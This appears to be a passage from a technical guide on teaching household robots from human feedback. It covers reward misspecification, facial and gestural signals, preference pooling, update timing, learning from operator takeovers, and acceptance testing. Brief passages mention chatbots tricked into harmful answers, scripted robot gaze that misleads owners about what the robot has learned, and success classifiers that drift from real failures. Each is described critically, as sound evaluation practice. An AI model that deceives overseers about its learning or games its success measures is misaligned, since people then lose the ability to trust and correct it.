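A wrong discount factor $\gamma$ is a less obvious source of error. Suppose the owner carries a mug to the shelf, three steps further than the counter. If her $\gamma$ is 0.9, she does this whenever the shelf is worth more than $1/0.9^3 \approx 1.4$ times as much as the counter. A robot that assumes $\gamma = 0.5$ will conclude that the shelf is worth at least $1/0.5^3 = 8$ times as much. If the designer later corrects $\gamma$ but keeps the learned reward, the robot will walk up to 19 extra steps to reach a shelf, even though the owner might not have walked more than three. Skalse and Abate prove that almost any natural teacher model has this weakness, which they find surprising because researchers often choose $\gamma$ somewhat arbitrarily.

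The same paper also shows limits on reuse across tasks. A learned reward that is right in one environment stays right when the robot starts from a different place, but it may be wrong when the robot's actions have different effects, even if the teacher model was correct. For example, a reward learned on a dry floor might favour the wrong route on a wet one, where the wheels slide. However, the proofs require exact agreement about the best policies and allow almost any reward function. Some of the problem cases may disappear if the designer knows that the reward depends on just a few features.

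Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions to see how large the errors can get. Their measure removes differences that have no effect on decisions, and it is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies alike. Subtracting one set of rewards from the other wouldn't work, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing any decision, and two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but lead to opposite behaviour. Using their measure, they conclude that a very mild error in the teacher model can lead to a very large error in the reward.

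This describes what can happen, but doesn't show how often it does. Shah's program scored about 80% on average when it assumed noisy rationality, although that assumption was wrong for eleven of the twelve demonstrators. A designer can reasonably expect a simple teacher model to work much of the time, but can't infer from its success in one task that it will be safe in the next.

### Reading faces in a second task

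Human signals such as frowns might carry over between tasks more easily than rewards do. A frown at a spilled drink looks much like a frown at a dropped plate, so a robot that has learned to read frowns could use them as feedback on a new task.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi, which earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care, but nobody asked them to teach it. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict which of the three events had just happened, using a short stretch of a viewer's face and head movements. Because the network received no information about the taxi's situation, they could later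 apply it to another task.

Facial reactions are a weak signal. Six of the researchers watched the recorded faces and tried to rank the three events, with the meaning of the events hidden. Five did better than guessing on average, but only one did so convincingly. The network ranked the events significantly better than chance on recordings it hadn't trained on, from the same 17 people.

Cui and colleagues then made two further tests:

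| | Taxi | Sorting cans with a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | Better than chance | Correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking |
| New people | 9 of 10 sessions beat a random policy | Not tested |

In the tests with new people, the taxi updated its beliefs from live reactions, and in seven of the ten sessions it ended up favouring a reward function that leads to the best behaviour. This is better evidence than the nine sessions that beat a random policy, which is a low bar. In the second task, 14 of the original viewers watched an arm put cans or other objects into a recycling bin. The network's scores ranked eight movements with a correlation of 0.70 ($p = 0.034$), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

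That result supports reusing signals, but the conditions were favorable. Each movement's score was an average over about a dozen viewers, while a robot at home would have only its owner's face to go on. The researchers also adapted the method to the new task by replacing the three-way prediction with a positive or negative one and averaging it over the whole movement, because people seemed to react to the arm more slowly. No test changed both the person and the task, as would happen if a manufacturer shipped the network with its robots.

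People may also smile less as the robot improves, just as they praise it less, and Cui and colleagues note that their model doesn't account for changing expectations. They also point out that their viewers kept their attention on the robot, whereas an owner at home may be frowning at something else, such as an email.

### Learning what the signals mean

A robot could instead learn each owner's signals from scratch. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) had a robot learn a task and the meaning of the teacher's gestures at the same time. The robot could recognise the gestures and treated each one as standing for an action, but it had to learn which action. From the start, it interpreted nods as praise and head shakes as criticism.

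When praise or criticism changes the robot's preference for an action in some state, the robot also makes the same change to its preference for that action under the gesture it saw in that state. Suppose the owner points left in twenty states, and the robot gets praise for moving its left hand in three of them. It can then try the same movement in the other seventeen. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $I$ gestures, the number of things to learn falls from $S \times A$ to $S + I \times A$. The harder version of the robot experiment had 864 states, nine actions and nine gestures, so the number fell from 7,776 to 945.

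| | Praise and criticism only | With unexplained gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated sorting, steps to learn | 503 | 103 |
| Simulated maze, steps to learn | 393 | 39 |
| Real robot, few states, minutes of training | 33 | 25 |
| Real robot, many states, minutes of training | 67 | 31 |

The simulation figures are near-worst cases, since 99% of runs finished at least this quickly. The robot's times are averages over four sessions. Without gestures, the robot still hadn't fully learned the harder version after an hour.

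The simulated robot tolerated missing gestures well. When only one state in ten had a gesture, it learned about as fast as with none. Wrong gestures did more harm, though the robot usually still learned faster than with no gestures when 30% were wrong. When half were wrong, its near-worst learning time for sorting doubled to about 1,000 steps.

The method had more trouble when the robot learned from a fixed reward for reaching the goal instead of from a teacher's head nods. The maze had several equally good routes, and the robot sometimes found a different one from the teacher's and then attached the wrong meaning to her gesture. With gestures in half of the squares, it took about 67,000 steps to learn, compared with 25,000 without any. In a simpler maze with only one good route, gestures never slowed it down. Head nods also solved the problem, because the teacher could use them to correct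 a wrong interpretation.

Only the first author taught the real robot, using one gesture per action and seeing on a screen which gesture the robot had stored for the current situation. Najar and colleagues say they need larger user studies. They also didn't use the gestures the robot had already learned to teach it a second task, which is where an owner would save the most time.

Their robot relied on nods whose meaning it knew. An earlier method that they review starts with lists of possible tasks and possible meanings for the teacher's signals, and looks for the combination that best fits all the signals so far. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether a mug belongs on the shelf to its right or the windowsill to its left, and the owner gives feedback in a language it doesn't speak. She says "ba" when it moves right and "do" when it moves left. Either the shelf is correct and "ba" means good,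 or the windowsill is correct and "ba" means bad. More steps to the left and right can't settle this, just as watching the owner's route could not reveal whether she liked it. But if the robot backs away from both places and she says "do", then "do" must mean bad, because that move is wrong for either task. The mug therefore belongs on the shelf. This works only if the correct task is on the list and she uses her words consistently.

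### Pooling teachers who disagree

A manufacturer could also ask a hundred people whether the robot should carry mugs fast or slowly, and train every robot on the answers. Suppose fast carrying is worth 1 to each of 60 people, who like to save time, and costs each of the other 40 people 5, because they worry about spills. If everyone answers according to their own interest, fast carrying wins by 60 to 40. But its average value is

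$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-5) = -1.4$$

The Bradley-Terry model would give fast carrying a reward $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ higher than slow carrying. Asking a thousand more people with the same mix of views would only make this estimate more precise.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this a problem of *hidden context*, which is anything that influences people's answers but is missing from the robot's data. Here the hidden context is who answered. The robot's current skill and the task can be hidden context too, so the three claims at the start of this section are all claims that it is safe to leave something out of the data. Even one owner's answers can depend on hidden context. If she wants her coffee fast on weekdays and doesn't mind waiting on Sundays, a robot that doesn't record the day will pool her answers as if they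 were votes from two people.

They prove that when every pair of options comes up equally often, a reward learned with the Bradley-Terry model ranks the options by *Borda count*. This voting rule scores an option by how often people prefer it to the others, averaged over those others. The outcome can therefore depend on which options the designer includes. Suppose the robot may also leave the mug on the table. The 60 people in a hurry like that least, while the 40 cautious ones would rather have it than fast carrying:

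| Behaviour | Preferred to fast | Preferred to slow | Preferred to leaving it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it fast | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Carry it slowly | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Leave it on the table | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Slow carrying now wins, although nobody has changed their preference between fast and slow. Siththaranjan and colleagues also conclude that people have a reason to misreport their preferences, and the example shows why. If the 60 claimed they would rather leave the mug than have it carried slowly, the average for slow carrying would fall to 40% and fast carrying would win again.

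These figures assume that everyone always chooses the option they prefer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person who gains only 1 from fast carrying chooses it 73% of the time, and a person who loses 5 almost never does. Fast carrying would then lose with only 44% of the votes, because people choose less consistently when they have less at stake. But if the 60 gained 3 each, fast carrying would win with 57% of the votes even though its average value would still be negative, at −0.2.

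Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range for fast carrying would be a sign to the designer that something is missing from the data. They tested the method on data for training chatbots, in which some people had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless, and it detected the conflict between the two aims. A cautious version, which lowered the scores of answers with a wide range, was also much less likely to give the higher score to harmful answers that users had obtained by tricking a chatbot.

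In the kitchen, that kind of caution would favour slow carrying. But no method can recover the loss of 5 from firm yes-or-no votes, since the 40 would vote the same way if they lost only 0.1. The designer would have to ask them to rate how much they mind. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a standard method of fitting such ratings arrives at the average value. That average is meaningful only if a 5 means the same to everyone, and Yu's study of rating scales suggests that it often doesn't.

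### Starting from other people's answers

A household robot usually doesn't need a single answer for everyone, because it knows whose kitchen it is in. The manufacturer can use the hundred earlier answers as a prior for each new owner. Before she has said anything, the robot gives a probability of 0.4 that she is one of the cautious people. Fast carrying is worthwhile only if that probability $p$ satisfies

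$$(1-p) \times 1 - p \times 5 > 0, \quad\text{so}\quad p < \tfrac16$$

The robot therefore starts by carrying mugs slowly. Then it shows her a clip of a slow trip and a clip of a fast one. If she prefers the slow trip, the probability that she is cautious rises to 0.71, using the answer rates above. If she prefers the fast trip, the probability drops below 0.01 and the robot can speed up. Even if one cautious owner in twenty picked the wrong clip by accident, the probability would drop to 0.04.

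Similarly, the robot can use the same SIRL features for everyone while keeping separate weights for each owner. Cui and colleagues think a single network for faces will be useful to most people, but they expect that training it on a particular person or task will make it more accurate and help people who were poorly represented in the original data.

A shared prior is most likely to fail for that last group. An owner with a tremor may want her mug carried slowly and only half full, and if none of the first hundred people wanted that, the robot won't have it on its list. The robot needs to detect that none of its explanations fits her answers, and to give her feedback more weight than feedback from the first hundred people.

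## Updating the robot and testing what it has learned

However much weight the robot gives to its owner's feedback, its designer has to decide when that feedback takes effect. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, sort teaching systems by this timing. Suppose the owner pushes the arm away from the laptop:

| When the robot updates | Name on their scale | What she sees after the push |
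|---|---|---|
| Never | No coupling | Every later trip goes over the laptop again |
| Once, when teaching is over | Singular | The robot repeats the mistake all afternoon and avoids the laptop the next day |
| After each trip | Iterative | The next trip goes around the laptop |
| At every step | Step | The rest of the same trip changes |

Many systems combine these. A robot might adjust its grip continuously but revise its routes overnight.

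A late update lets the designer discard accidental pushes before training. All the feedback in the batch also refers to one fixed policy, which makes it easier to interpret. But the owner has to teach without seeing the result. If she gives ten demonstrations with blue mugs and the robot learns "blue", she can't find out until after the tenth. With an update after each trip, she could try a white mug after the second. Updating at every step is faster still, but one clumsy push immediately changes the robot's behaviour, and the policy changes while she is judging it.

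### What teachers believe about the robot's learning

Dallas and colleagues started from the 195 works cited in one survey and kept the 20 in which a person taught a robot and influenced what it did. For each work, they compared when the robot actually updated with when the teacher would have thought it did.

In three of the studies, the robot learned nothing, but its gaze and responses made it look as if it were learning. People exaggerated their movements, changed their timing and adapted their demonstrations, but this did not affect the robot's later behaviour. Much the same was true for the people who corrected the scripted arm in the study by Wang's group.

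Hou's group compared two versions of a robot that learned only after the teaching session, one of which moved to a new position between demonstrations. People who taught that version thought it more important to vary their examples, and that version learned better. A designer can therefore get better examples without updating the robot any sooner.

The 20 studies support the claim that people respond to what they see the robot do, whether or not it is learning. They are much weaker evidence about the best time to update the robot. In one study, teachers spent less time and mental effort on a robot that learned during the session than on one that collected all its demonstrations first, but the robot that learned during the session also asked for particular demonstrations. In another, a robot did better when people answered comparison questions after demonstrating, but the questions added a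 new kind of information as well as another update. Dallas and colleagues suggest that the main problem with a single late update is a lack of varied examples, not just a lack of repeated updates.

Their selection was also small and, they say, not meant to be comprehensive. No robot in it relied purely on updates at every step. At least one classification looks doubtful. They cite RLIF among the systems that don't learn from the interaction, but RLIF trains a robot to avoid behaviour that makes people intervene. A better test would give two groups the same robot, questions and visible signals, and change only when the robot updates.

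### Showing the teacher what the robot expects

A robot can make its learning visible by predicting what the teacher will do next. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, have it pick the action that is most probable given everything it currently believes:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_\theta P(a \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

Here $b(\theta)$ is the probability the robot gives to each possible reward function $\theta$. Suppose it gives 0.8 to "mugs only" and 0.2 to "all containers", and the owner picks up a bowl. The robot predicts that she will put it back on the table, so it looks at the table. If bowls belong on the shelf, she learns from this that they are worth demonstrating, without having to stop teaching to run a test. The robot can also turn its head more slowly when it is less confident.

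Huang and colleagues had 87 people on Mechanical Turk teach a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Everyone taught the task first without the predictions and then with them. The effect depended on what the learner started with:

| The learner at the start | Its final accuracy with predictions | The teacher's estimate of what it knew |
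|---|---|---|
| Strongly favoured the nearest bin for everything | Better | No significant improvement |
| Had no favourite rule | No significant difference | More accurate for both rules |
| Could not represent shape | Worse | More accurate for the shape rule |

In the first case, people saw the learner guess wrongly about outer objects and demonstrated more of them. In the last case, they also gave it more examples, until they realised that it couldn't learn the rule. Those extra examples probably distorted the features it did have, as happened with the robot that lacked a feature for the laptop. The predictions always came second, so practice may have helped a little, but it would not alone explain why the learner improved in only one of the three cases.

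The researchers then tested gaze on a PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels, with 17 students and the learner that favoured the nearest bin. Nobody told the students what the gaze meant. Nine worked out that it was related to the robot's estimate of the rule, and they taught the robot significantly better with gaze. The other eight thought that the robot was watching the object or nodding, and got no benefit. Almost nobody noticed the changes in head speed. Huang and colleagues treat these results as trends because the group was small and included only students. A manufacturer could try giving owners a one-sentence explanation of the gaze. The robot should also compute its gaze from its current estimate of the rule, because a scripted glance would mislead owners about what it had learned.

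### Learning from a takeover

With today's larger systems, a person usually corrects the robot by taking over by remote control. The recording then contains the robot's actions before the takeover, the person's actions, and the outcome. The designer has to decide what the robot should learn from each.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced HIL-SERL in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. An operator gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, then watches the robot practise and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or runs into trouble. A classifier trained on camera images rewards the robot when it completes the task.

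HIL-SERL keeps two stores of experience. The operator's corrections go into both, while the robot's own actions go into only one. Each training batch draws equally from the two stores, so at least half of every batch consists of human actions, however rarely the operator steps in. The robot learns the value of each action from the reward, so it can come to prefer a faster movement of its own instead of copying the human.

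The researchers warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and completing the task for the robot. Suppose the robot keeps heading for the laptop, and each time its owner takes the controls and delivers the mug herself. Heading for the laptop then appears to lead to a delivered mug, so the robot overestimates the value of going that way. Short corrections that hand control back to the robot avoid much of this problem.

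Physical Intelligence applied takeovers to a large vision-language-action model. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a method called RECAP, in which people label each attempt as a success or a failure and expert operators step in during some attempts. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain before success. Suppose it predicts 40 steps, and ten steps later it predicts 25. The robot is five steps ahead of the prediction, so those actions have an advantage of

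$$-10 - 25 - (-40) = +5$$

If the network had still predicted 38 steps, the advantage would have been −8. RECAP labels an action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold for the task and "negative" otherwise, and trains the model on all the actions together with their labels. When the robot works, the program gives the model the "positive" label so that it produces actions of that kind. Human corrections always count as positive, which assumes that the operator's corrections are good.

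RECAP collects a batch of attempts, retrains the model, and repeats. Amin and colleagues point out that a person taking over from the robot disrupts the task, that even experts make these corrections inconsistently, and that corrections can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and let the robot refine the finer details through its own practice.

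Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, so some 2026 systems leave it unchanged and train a small network to adjust its actions. Physical Intelligence's *RL Token* (2026) gives the small network a compact summary of what the large model has computed. The company reports that a robot can learn very precise tasks this way with minutes to a few hours of practice.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, from the robot maker AgiBot and South China University of Technology, add a model of how people correct the robot. For each dimension $i$ of the movement, it predicts the corrected action $\hat a_i$ and how much people's corrections vary, $\sigma_i$. The small network may improve on the corrected action, but it has to keep this quantity low:

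$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{(a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Suppose the owner's corrections to the mug's height typically vary by 0.5 centimetres and her sideways corrections by 4 centimetres. A deviation of 2 centimetres then adds 16 to the sum if it is vertical but only 0.25 if it is sideways, so the robot copies her height closely but can look for a better route sideways. This works if her sideways corrections vary because the difference doesn't matter to her. But she may be moving the mug further aside when it is full, and a robot that can't detect this would wrongly treat the sideways distance as unimportant to her.

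*ReF-HIL*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026), also uses the robot's actions from just before a takeover. It lowers the value of up to ten actions from the last second. Operators can also mark a situation as unrecoverable, so the robot learns that nothing good follows from it. Blaming the most recent actions is reasonable if the operator reacts quickly, but Wang's group found that people let a poorly performing robot make large errors before stepping in, so the real mistake may have come earlier.

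ReF-HIL also learns which actions are close to what people do in each situation. The robot can choose whichever of these actions it expects to work best, with no penalty for differing from the human action. If it chooses an action that isn't close enough, training shifts its choices back toward those that are.

### How much the takeovers helped

These results come from different robots and tasks, so the percentages in different rows are not comparable:

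| System | Result | Comparison | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 100% success on every task, in 5.4 seconds on average | 49.7% and 9.6 seconds for imitation learning | University |
| RECAP | More than twice as many successes per hour on varied laundry and espresso, with about half the failures | The same model before it practised on the task | Company |
| BEE | 91.2% average success on three real tasks and one simulated one | 57.5% for RL Token, 38.8% for the original model | Company and university |
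| ReF-HIL | 91.7–100% success on five tasks | 5–86.7% for imitating corrections, 0–16.7% for HIL-SERL | University |

Of the four, only HIL-SERL directly tests what happens when nobody takes over to correct the robot. The researchers removed the corrections and gave the robot 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. The success rate fell from 100% to 48% for inserting a memory card and to zero for assembling a car dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan.

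The effect of takeovers in RECAP is harder to isolate. For box assembly, Physical Intelligence collected 600 attempts without takeovers and 360 with them in each of two rounds. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round and had doubled by the end of the second, but the company did not report how the robot would have done without the takeovers. In two laundry experiments, the robot improved without any takeovers. In the stricter one, which required folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up, labels of success and failure were enough for the robot to reach a 97% success rate after two rounds of 600 attempts.

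BEE's average comes from tests in which each method had the same amount of practice. At plugging in a phone charger, RL Token scored 58.3% with that amount but 96.7% with about three times as much, close to BEE's 100%, so BEE's advantage on this task was mostly that it learned faster. People also intervened less with BEE on all three real tasks, though on one they still controlled the robot 65% of the time.

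HIL-SERL scored 100% in its own paper but at most 16.7% in the ReF-HIL comparison, which shows how much depends on the setting. The Tsinghua team adapted the published code to their robot and gave every method the same 20 demonstrations and the same training schedule. Their tasks differed from the original ones, and HIL-SERL may have needed longer to learn them. Researchers also usually know best how to tune their own method, which tends to give it an advantage.

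The ReF-HIL experiments support letting the robot depart from human actions. When the researchers penalized these departures on a cable-routing task, the success rate after about 70 minutes was 45% instead of 90%, although they trained each version only once.

Other teams use the same recordings differently. According to *PACER* (2026), some give the corrected stretches priority in training, some turn each takeover into a comparison between the robot's action and the person's, and a system called Hi-ORS trains only on attempts that score above a threshold. *OopsieRecover* (2026) uses a vision-language model to propose reasons why the person intervened, based on the scene, the robot's movement, the takeover and a short written comment. The robot can then apply the correction in similar situations without changing its behaviour elsewhere. For example, if the owner pulls the arm away from an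 open laptop, the robot shouldn't also start avoiding closed books.

Robots can also learn with less human help. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots share what they learn from their attempts. Operators label the outcomes and reset the scenes but don't show the robots what they should have done. This approach suits tasks where only the outcome matters and anyone can recognise success.

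### Acceptance tests

The designer should stop all updates before testing, because otherwise the robot may change between the first test and the last. Any later update calls for a new test, which is another reason to update in batches once the robot is in daily use.

The first tests should each change one thing about a trip that the robot already does well:

| Change to the taught trip | What the robot should do |
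|---|---|
| A white mug replaces the blue one | The same as before |
| A bowl replaces the mug in the same spot | Leave it on the table, if the rule is "mugs only" |
| Someone moves the laptop into the planned route | Go around it at the usual distance |
| The mug is full instead of empty | Keep it just as level |

The robot should change its behaviour in some of these tests and not in others, so that it can't pass by ignoring every change or by reacting to every change. The tests follow the same logic as the contrasts used to prepare the teacher, but they must use cases the robot hasn't trained on.

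The tester should next try new objects and rooms, including combinations that the robot has never encountered. The tester should also interrupt the robot. The HIL-SERL researchers forced the gripper open during one task and moved the computer board while the robot was inserting a memory card, and the robot recovered from both disturbances. They presented these as examples and did not report how often it recovered, so the examples show that the robot can recover but not how reliably.

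#### How many trials are enough

One failure is enough to show that the robot hasn't learned "mugs only", if it confidently puts bowls on the shelf. Showing that failures are rare takes many more trials. If the robot fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of 20 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{20}$. The largest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing them is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

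A robot that succeeds in all 20 of its trials could still have a failure rate as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot carrying ten mugs a day, one per trip, would fail on about ten trips a week.

| Trials, all successful | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If the 20 trials cover four rooms with five trials each, the result for any single room is very uncertain. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the robot's real work, and a hundred trips with the same mug provide little evidence of how well it will carry jugs.

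Repeating the test until the robot passes defeats the test's purpose. A robot that fails 14% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 20 trials without a failure, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests.

#### A second judge

The person who taught the robot may have grown used to its faults, so someone else should judge the same trips. Ideally, this person watches recordings without knowing which version of the robot they show.

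The two judges can agree on most trips by chance. If each rejects 2 of the 20 trips at random, they will agree on about 16, so the designer should check whether they reject the same trips. If they don't, the problem may be their different standards rather than the robot. For example, the owner may accept a mug passing 20 centimetres from the laptop while her partner wants 50. They need to agree on a distance before anyone retrains the robot.

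#### Predicting the robot

Finally, the owner should take the prediction test described earlier, this time predicting whole trips. Huang and colleagues measured the gap between a teacher's estimate of the learner's performance and its true performance. If the owner expects the robot to succeed on 19 of 20 trips and it succeeds on 15, the gap is 0.20, and she is likely to leave it unsupervised when she shouldn't.

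She can predict the right total by accident. She might expect 16 successes and see 16, but still be wrong about eight of the trips. The designer should check each trip's prediction against what happened, and ask her to predict the route as well as the outcome. If the robot does well but she can't predict what it will do, the designer should prepare her better rather than train the robot more.

### Finding the cause of a failure

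| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The robot repeats a corrected mistake for the rest of the day | It updates only after the session | Tell the owner when it learns, or update after each trip |
| It looks attentive but is no better a week later | Its signals are scripted, or the feedback never reaches training | Compare its behaviour on one fixed trip before and after an update |
| It keeps predicting the wrong place for bowls, however many she shows it | It lacks a feature | Add the feature before collecting more examples |
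| It works in the usual kitchen and fails with a new tablecloth | The training scenes were too similar | Vary the scene and keep the task the same |
| After one push near the laptop, it takes wide detours around everything | It applied the correction too broadly | Record what prompted the push, and show it cases where no detour is necessary |
| It often gets into trouble and needs rescuing | It credits its own mistakes with the success of the rescue | Make shorter corrections, and lower the value of the actions before them |
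| It never becomes faster or smoother than the operator | It is copying the corrections | Let it practise for a reward, without a penalty for departing from human actions |
| Its measured success rises while people see more failures | The success classifier is wrong | Check the classifier against people's labels and retrain it |

The same failure can have several causes. A robot that fails with a new tablecloth may have learned to recognise the table, or its camera may not pick out a white mug on white cloth. Trying a blue mug on the new cloth would help show which is the cause. After the repair, the designer should add the failed case to the test set and run all the earlier tests again, since a change that helps the robot with white mugs may have altered how it handles jugs.
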